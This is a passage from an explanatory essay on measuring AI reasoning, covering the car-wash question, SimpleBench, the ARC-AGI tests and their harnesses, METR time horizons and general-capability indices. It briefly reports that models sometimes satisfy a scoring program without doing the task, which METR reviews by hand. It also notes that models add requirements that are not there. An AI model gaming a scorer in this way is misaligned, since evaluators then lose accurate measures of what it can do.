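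The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it favoured walking by odds of only about 2.5 to 1. Needing the car multiplied the odds of driving by about 12, bringing them to roughly 5 to 1 in favour of driving. The other models started with a stronger preference for walking, so a similar increase often wasn't enough to make them favour driving. In Opper's test, with slightly different wording and a request for reasons, GPT-OSS-120B was right only once in ten runs.

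Li and colleagues used a broader set of 500 prompts to measure how much a misleading detail lowers accuracy. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions, with a strong, medium or weak cue toward the wrong answer. Average accuracy across 14 models was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one. The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car. They got 61.5% of those questions right, compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds of hidden requirement, such as whether a service is on offer.

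The rest of the prompt also affects whether a model answers correctly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with a short reasoning framework in the prompt, and the model was right 20 times out of 20, then 100 out of 100 in a further check. With the same framework inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, it was right 6 times out of 20 with one and 0 out of 20 with the other. So the model often failed a question it was able to answer. In the 100-run check, every answer also mentioned that the car had to be there, which is better evidence of understanding than "drive" alone. But a prompt that works on one question may only push a model toward caution. Li and colleagues found that a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on the broad set did not improve it on the pairs.

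### Everyday trick questions

SimpleBench is a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of which contain a trap. In a made-up question of this style, Ana pours two litres of water into a colander over the sink, and then another half litre. How much water is in the colander a minute later? The answer is almost none, because the water drains out, and the trap is to add the two amounts. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* explains that each question has six options, that every model answers the whole set five times, and that the writers meant the questions to be hard for the models of the day.

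SimpleBench's own page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, lists an average score of 83.7% for nine people without special training. Random guessing would score about 17%.

| Model | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 version | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
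| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

The scores up to Gemini 3 Pro come from an earlier leaderboard that SimpleBench published. Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records in a newsletter, listed Claude Fable 5's score as a new record in June. The last score is less certain because it comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from 8 September by the browser company Tabbit, which marks it as unverified. The same copy lists GPT-6 Astra at 83.6% and its Pro version at 86.5%.

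The human sample is too small to say with confidence whether people or the best models are ahead. The nine people answered 25 questions each. Even if we treat their 225 answers as independent, chance alone leaves a margin of about five points either way, so the true average for people like them could easily be anywhere from 79% to 89%. The best models of 2026 all fall in that range. The title of the SimpleBench page was clearly right about the models of 2024, but it is doubtful now.

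SimpleBench also has the weakness that Li and colleagues found in one-sided tests. When most questions contain a trap, a model can gain points by treating every question as a trap. The standard prompt also says that the model always picks "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint if the numbers in a question are meant to mislead. To rule this out, the writers would need to add matching versions of the questions in which the obvious answer is correct. For example, Ana could pour her water into a bucket, and a model that still answered "almost none" would lose the point.

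### Whether failures are getting rarer

Programs trained on text can now interpret the trophy sentence, which refutes any claim made in 2012 that none could, even if they do it differently from people. Failures on the car-wash question support the claim that many models of early 2026 knew what a car wash was but didn't reliably use that knowledge. These failures don't show that language models can't use it, because some models answered correctly every time, and others did with a better prompt.

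Whenever models master one set of questions, somebody finds another that they get wrong. Sceptics can point to this pattern, but it would continue even if failures were becoming much rarer, because people share the questions that models get wrong and forget the rest. Suppose a writer needed five attempts in 2023 to find an everyday question that fooled the best model, and needs 500 now. A new embarrassing example would still appear every month, because thousands of people are trying. The number of attempts needed would be a much better measure than the examples, but hardly anyone records it.

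Models have improved greatly on fixed questions. The best models' error rate on SimpleBench fell from 58% with o1-preview to less than 20% in about two years. Some of this may come from leaked questions or from training aimed at traps. The car-wash question is now useless for measuring progress in new models, since the right answer and explanations of it are widely available online. In a later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 12 of 35 models chose to drive, compared with 11 of 53 on the first try in the earlier test. The two lists of models differ, so even this small rise may not reflect any real improvement.

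Some evidence suggests that the kind of mistake models make has changed too. On the pairs by Li and colleagues, the five best models missed a requirement in at most 4% of cases but applied one that wasn't there in 12% to 19%. A user would notice the first mistake when they arrived without the car, but might never notice the second, because unnecessary caution usually wastes only a little time or money. Nobody has shown that training against the first mistake caused the second, and people also make both.

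Repeating the experiment on newer models would help, but it would require new pairs, because future models may see the original 100 in training. Researchers would have to write new pairs by the same rules for each generation and test some older models on them to check that they are as hard as the originals. If the newer models did better on the new pairs too, the gap in reliability would be closing, but an improvement on only the published pairs would mostly come from having learned those questions.

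## Puzzles that people find easy and machines have not seen

Even new everyday questions involve things that a model has read about many times, such as suitcases and car washes. In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that need almost no such knowledge. ARC Prize, the foundation he later co-founded, has since added two harder versions.

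These tests bear on all three arguments. ARC Prize looks for puzzles that ordinary people can solve and machines can't, and if the easy–hard argument is right, machines should get stuck on them. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals, so a shortage of facts can't explain a machine's failure. Mitchell thought common sense would have to start from much the same knowledge. ARC Prize also hides the puzzles it uses for official scores and tries to give each one a different rule. Teams can't prepare for them as directly as for chess, so a success should be harder to dismiss with the first-step argument than Deep Blue's was.

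### One grid puzzle

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, wrote simpler puzzles in Chollet's format, each about one concept, such as "above and below". In one puzzle, the solver gets a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids. Each "before" grid has several coloured shapes, and some of them are gone in the "after" grid. The solver must find a rule that explains every pair. Someone who suspects that a certain colour disappears can check that idea against the other pairs. The correct rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and must produce the matching "after" grid with every cell right.

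People see the grids as pictures, while models usually get them as rows of digits, with 0 for the background and other digits for the colours. The digits are only labels, but a model could treat them as numbers.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. On average, a puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that each puzzle had been solved by at least two people, while language models without a reasoning stage scored 0%.

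### Games without instructions

The third version replaces the grids with small video games. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, starting with a deliberately easy one, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

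To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could play both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also required that random play beat a level less than once in 10,000 tries. Only 25 games are public. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 more are for a contest.

The score depends on how many moves a player makes, because each move is a piece of experience and ARC Prize wants to measure how much experience a player needs. If people need h moves to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is (h/a)², with a cap for very fast solutions. When people need 20 moves, a model that needs 40 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.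 A model that finished only the first level of every game, using three to four times as many moves as people, would score about 0.5%.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. Many games had six or more finishers, but an ordinary person who played all the games would probably still score well below 100%. The human move count h is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who gave up.

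### How the scores rose

| Test | When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner, a search through hand-written operations | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Contest winner, a language model that trains further on each puzzle | About 54% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Early version of OpenAI's o3 | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
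| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner, a small model trained on generated puzzles | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

The contest systems had limited computing power and were tested on a different hidden set of puzzles from the commercial models, so small differences in score between the two groups mean little. The two Astra scores still appear to be the records as of early October 2026.

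Costs also vary widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at $0.52 each. Running Astra on the 55 hidden games cost $26,098 with the standard harness, or about $475 a game, and $18,817 with the provider's harness, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. Astra matches people in the number of moves, but even its cheaper run cost roughly twenty times as much per game as a human tester.

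### Why the two harnesses give different scores

A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model write notes in its reply and read them on the next turn, but doesn't keep the private reasoning behind its move. OpenAI's harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets too long.

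| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Keeping the history made far more difference than extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The article also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

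The provider's harness gives the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers could remember their earlier thinking. With it, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, described this in OpenAI's announcement as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. It also tests whether a model can decide what to write down, and Astra is clearly worse at that than at working out the games.

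Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that Astra's record depends on heavy prompt optimization and on software that rivals can't use. The first complaint would be serious if Astra's harness contained hints about the games. ARC Prize had already seen a harness that Duke University researchers developed on a few public games raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and leave it at 0.0% on another. But Astra's harness, the Provider Adapter, only manages memory, according to ARC Prize, and Astra did well with it on practically all the hidden games.

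Memory isn't the whole explanation either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. But tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%, so most of the rise to 99.9% must have come from the newer model.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general AI. It points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and a definite way to win. They also test learning only within one game, so a model can do very well at them and still forget everything afterwards. Forrester found the same weakness, which also appeared in the psychologists' test.

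### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct grid doesn't show which rule the solver used. Suppose each row of a puzzle has three colours and the answer is always the middle one. A model receives the colours as digits, say 1 4 7 with the answer 4, and 2 3 9 with the answer 3. "Take the middle one" and "take the second-smallest number" both fit these rows. Both also give 6 for a new row, 5 6 8, but for 6 2 8 the first rule gives 2 and the second gives 6. Only the first rule would make sense to someone looking at colours.

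Beger, Yi and colleagues looked for rules like this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). The group includes Mitchell, whose earlier work, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), found a large gap between people and GPT-4 on ConceptARC. The group gave all 480 ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. They presented the puzzles as digits and as images, with and without the option of running Python code. Team members then judged whether each rule used the intended idea, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or was wrong.

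| With Python, medium effort | Right grids, from digits | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Right grids, from images | Intended rules, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw images, got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. So o3 got slightly more grids right than people did but relied on the intended ideas less often. In the puzzle about the top and bottom shapes, Claude gave the intended rule, while Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the colour's number, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule happened to fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

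The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The team could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers, because they were missing or unclear. If all of these were unintended, people's share of unintended rules would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be well below 20 points. People also never saw the digits, which probably led the models to treat colours as numbers. A model's stated rule may not be how it reached its answer, though Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases they checked.

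With images, by contrast, accuracy understates the models' ability to abstract. All three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, and they often got the size of the grid wrong. A poor score on images can therefore reflect trouble with seeing or drawing rather than with abstraction. This fits the easy–hard argument better than the common-sense one.

Later models may behave similarly. In a small experiment in the same paper, the team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "@", which shouldn't matter to anyone who has understood a puzzle. GPT-5.2's score on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from about 79% to 65%, and its score on ARC-AGI-2 fell by about a third, from 23% to 15%. The team suspects that the model was trained on puzzles in the usual digits. Another possible explanation is that unusual strings of symbols are harder to process.

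### Follow-ups with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 study on the models of 2026, but two later projects are similar. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) reasoned that someone who understands a rule can use it in more than one way. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Besides answering each puzzle, the models had to write a program for the rule, judge which of five new pairs of grids obeyed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid. The models answered 63% to 89% of the puzzles correctly but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

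Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that passes each test 80% of the time would pass all five only 33% of the time if its errors were independent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Beger and colleagues checked for this with 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had fully passed. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with five repeats of a single test. So most of these failures look like ordinary unreliability, and only a small part comes from having to use the rule in a new way. The team also ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort. No group of people took the five tests, so the results of 1% to 8% are hard to interpret.

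Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts, each with ten test grids instead of one to three. They tested only models that anyone can download, which usually trail the best commercial ones. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It did well when a puzzle depended on finding the centre (83%) and badly when it had to count (33%) or tell whether things were the same (36%).

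A person who had grasped the rule would presumably apply it to all ten grids, apart from slips, though the researchers didn't test people on this. They also looked at the numbers inside the model as it read the examples. Puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving a shape, produced similar patterns even when the puzzles looked quite different. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that models form stable abstractions of such operations, but they have not shown that the model uses these patterns to find its answers. If it does, these models have something like the right idea but apply it unreliably, as also seemed to happen in many of the car-wash failures.

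### What the fall of three versions shows

On the overturned view, people took each version of ARC-AGI for a barrier, and models overcame each one, the later ones much faster. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. Scores rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months on ARC-AGI-2, and from 0.50% to 62.7% or 99.9% in less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Some people had also said beforehand what they expected or how they would interpret the scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, took low scores on preview games to mean that AI lacked "the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said in the spring that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI. ARC Prize had expected that models able to finish the games would still need more moves than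 people, and it now says this was not true of Astra. Anyone who shared these expectations should find Astra's result surprising and adjust their forecast.

Those who hold the barrier view can reply that developers targeted each version of the test. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two, whether or not on purpose. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta, which are the official ARC colours, though its instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. A company can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the solutions, millions of times, so that hidden puzzles are no longer very new to it.

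The first scores on each new version support this reply. An early version of o3 got 88% on ARC-AGI-1, but the released o3 got 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98% on ARC-AGI-1 but 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3. A general ability to pick up new rules should have carried over better. Harder puzzles and lost memory explain some of the drop, but probably not all.

It is less clear whether anyone trained a model specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The public games are few, easier than the hidden ones and deliberately unlike them. But a company could generate thousands of its own games for training, and OpenAI was certainly paying attention to the test by July. Outsiders can't tell whether Astra's training included such games.

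Low opening scores on a fourth version would not settle whether the easy–hard argument is right, because they would partly result from ARC Prize's choice to design its tests around whatever models are bad at. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Most people can't do those things either, so such a test would have little bearing on the argument.

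A more useful test would need two new puzzle formats, both easy for most people. ARC Prize would publish one and keep the other secret, then try both on models that companies had finished before the first was announced, with each model's usual memory features switched on. If those models did about as well as ordinary people on their first attempt, it would be very hard to argue that success depends on preparation. If they failed, and later models mastered the published format but still failed the secret one, that would be strong evidence for the barrier view. If later models improved on both, their training would have taught them something more general than how to solve the published format.

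## Human difficulty and machine difficulty compared across many tasks

ARC Prize looks for puzzles that people can solve and machines can't, so its results don't show how often tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. To find that out, someone has to time people on a wide range of tasks and run models on the same ones. METR, a research group in Berkeley, has done this for software tasks.

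### Timing people and testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a skilled person from about a second to about 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, and looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a financial program run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

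Narayanan's objection that people pick examples because the examples are surprising applies less here. The group wrote the 66 shortest tasks without trying any model on them. Most of the longer tasks come from a collection whose designers wanted realistic tasks rather than tasks as hard as possible for people or AI.

Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 attempts. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, so a slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for each model:

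p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and p is the model's chance of success. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

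On the original tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For p to be 80% at 27 minutes, (27/289)ᵝ must equal 1/4, so β is about 0.58. With that value, the curve gives the model's chance of success on tasks of any other length.

| Human time | Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success |
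|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The longer METR's tasks take people, the less often machines succeed at them. If whatever people find easy were hard for machines, and vice versa, we would expect the opposite. A task can be long without being hard, like an eight-hour walk on flat ground, but METR's longest tasks were hard for people too. On many of them, fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded, although some people had given up early.

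These results count against an unrestricted easy–hard argument, but only for tasks like the ones tested, all of which a model can do by typing commands. Most of the tasks involve no images, and none requires a mouse or another person. They leave out seeing and moving, Moravec's main examples.

### How well human time predicts success

Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. The percentage is this high partly because the longest task takes about 100,000 times as long as the shortest. Similarly, age predicts height very well among people from birth to 20, but badly among people between 18 and 20.

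Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and a later set of 228 tasks. They compared how hard each task was for the models, by their estimate, with how long it took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily up to 2 minutes and again after 30 minutes, but hardly at all in between. So going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The way METR timed people may partly explain this plateau. In recordings of tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues saw people spend a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

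Longer tasks may be harder for a model just because they have more steps that can go wrong. If Opus 4.5 had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time, its 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and a 10% success rate on 16-hour tasks. The fitted curve is much flatter, with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and 33% success at 16 hours. A flatter curve is expected if some tasks of a given length are well within the model's abilities and others are beyond them.

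Results from repeated attempts at the same tasks fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the outcomes were independent. Something besides the time a task takes people therefore determines which tasks a model can do, and the easy–hard argument might still correctly identify part of it.

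Kwa and colleagues also tested models on real problems from METR's own code. Models failed all 30 attempts at one task, writing short comments in ten files, which was easy only for people who already knew the code. It was the simplest of the problems for the code's maintainers, who took less than five minutes, but an outside contractor needed 93 minutes. On these problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the models' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

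### Office work and other fields

In a broader set of tasks, the time a task takes people is a much weaker guide to how hard it is for machines. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on written examples of more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations, in fields from law to food preparation. People with relevant work experience rated 60% of the answers good enough to use without changes.

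The slope that Mertens and colleagues found implies that success falls from 60% to about 53% when a task takes humans ten times as long. The slope they calculated from METR's data implies a fall to about 34%. The workers' time estimates are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5 to hide a slope as steep as METR's. In about half of the job families, the time a task takes humans had no statistically reliable connection with success.

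This sample excludes some of what makes long jobs hard. GPT-4 first screened out tasks on which a language model would save a worker less than 10% of the time, which removed purely physical work. The prompts contained all the necessary information, the models didn't have to open files or consult anyone, and the instructions limited answers to 700 words. Even so, the results count against an unrestricted easy–hard argument, which requires models to do clearly better on tasks that are harder for humans. They also give reason not to assume that a model with a four-hour horizon in software has the same horizon in office work.

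In other domains, the relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI can be weaker still, or reversed. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found only a low correlation between human time and success on tasks that involve understanding videos. Epoch AI cites a benchmark of simple computer tasks on which people scored about 73%, typically taking less than two minutes per task, when the best systems scored a little over 40%. Those scores are now old, but they show that a system could fail at tasks people do quickly, even though it could find a fact in a text that would take a person days to read. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, adds spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as things people do quickly and AI finds hard. He also notes that METR's tasks are all automatically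 scored, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

How closely human difficulty matches machine difficulty depends heavily on which tasks one includes. In software, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models. In text-based office work, the time people need is only loosely related to the difficulty for models. The best examples for the easy–hard argument involve images, space and movement.

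### The trend in time horizons

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 60 minutes in early 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The measured speed of progress therefore depends on which tasks are used, though progress was fast on both sets.

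The latest figures are the least certain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those, relying on estimates for the rest. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. As Nguyen and Fithian noted in October 2026, METR's chart ends with Mythos, which was added in May. In March METR (2026) also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, a small change compared with the sixteenfold rise since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

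Cheating could make a bigger difference. A model sometimes finds a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, so METR has people review suspicious attempts and rescore them if necessary. Because the curve is so flat, those decisions can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model's curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's. If it passes through 60% at eight hours when suspicious attempts count as successes, the model's horizon is 16 hours. If it passes through only 45% when they count as failures, the horizon is less than 6 hours.

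METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues checked the longer ones for 16 kinds of messiness, such as surroundings that change while the model is working or mistakes it can't undo. Each kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict. The average task had about 3 of the 16, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15.

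However, on tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and tidier tasks. This doesn't fit a strong form of the barrier view, in which progress is confined to tidy problems. But it doesn't show what happens on tasks with 12 kinds of messiness, because the collection included no such tasks.

The trend is also evidence against one use of the first-step argument. In 2023 a sceptic could reasonably have said that success at one-minute programming tasks did not suggest that language models would ever manage eight-hour ones. With more training and better tools, language models can now do many of these longer tasks. Short and long programming tasks seem to lie on something like a continuum. Dreyfus could have answered that getting better at programming need not be progress towards general AI, so it matters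 whether models that improve at programming also improve at other things.

### One number for many benchmarks

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a similar pattern appears in the scores of AI models. Psychologists call the factor behind the human pattern *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that the debate about general intelligence in machines has mostly ignored psychologists' work on it.

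Epoch AI uses this pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. The method puts each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, close to zero when a model's capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty and close to 100% when it is far above. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, so Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

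Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension dominates AI models' scores on 39 benchmarks, which would not happen if the models' strengths were unrelated. "Claudiness" refers to the main remaining variation, which sets Anthropic's Claude models apart from the rest.

Epoch AI also compared pairs of benchmarks from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, with pairs from different categories. The median correlations were 0.68 and 0.79, so scores on even quite different skills mostly rise together. The index itself had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Squaring these correlations suggests that the index shares roughly 81% of its variation with the typical benchmark and 21% with the least typical. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the index is made from the same benchmarks.

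Old and new models also differ on almost everything, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and this raises the correlations. Suppose three old models score 20, 25 and 30 on a mathematics test and 30, 25 and 20 on a writing test, while three new ones score 70, 75 and 80 in mathematics and 80, 75 and 70 in writing. Within each generation, the better a model is at mathematics, the worse it is at writing, so the correlation is −1, but across all six it is about 0.95. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age, and the closest equivalent would be to compare models released at about the same time.

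Even a strong correlation among such models would have two possible explanations. Training on one kind of task may improve a model at others, as someone who believes in a continuum from narrow to general ability would expect. Or companies may choose training data for mathematics, programming and science separately, because customers want all three and benchmarks cover all three. Models could then improve in all three subjects even if training in one did nothing for the others.

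Benchmark designers add to the problem by favouring skills that are easy to score, and companies add to it by training for the tests that people watch. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the index measures a tendency to score highly on benchmarks, which is related to capability but may be a badly distorted picture of it. He adds that equal steps on the scale may not represent equal gains in ability, just as going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not really the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. Epoch AI itself calls the assumption that one number can capture a model's capabilities "over-simplified".

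New benchmarks can help distinguish the two explanations because nobody has trained for them yet. Models that had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-1 scored very low on ARC-AGI-3 at first, which favours the second explanation. But language models do many tasks that no company prepared them for individually, so training seems to carry over to some extent.

The general factor is also weak evidence for or against the easy–hard argument. It shows that the same tests tend to be hard for different models, not that those tests are also hard for people. The order of difficulty is different for people and models. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, people could finish games on which the best models scored less than 1%, while the same models beat most people at university-level mathematics.

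### Ten abilities of very different strength

Hendrycks and colleagues scored ten abilities separately before adding up the results. The ten categories come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical studies of mental tests. The table gives the score for each ability out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
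| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's scores partly fit the easy–hard argument. It got full marks for mathematics, which takes people years of schooling, but less than half marks for visual processing, which includes noticing what is wrong with a picture. It scored zero on tests of storing memories, such as recalling the gist of a story later. But it also got full marks for reading and writing and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, which includes everyday facts that people find easy.

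Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories gets 9 points from the two together, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. If the ten scores are multiplied and the tenth root taken, instead of being added, a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 then both score 0, which hides two years of progress. Neither formula is simply correct, since adding treats memory as a tenth of intelligence and multiplying treats it as indispensable.

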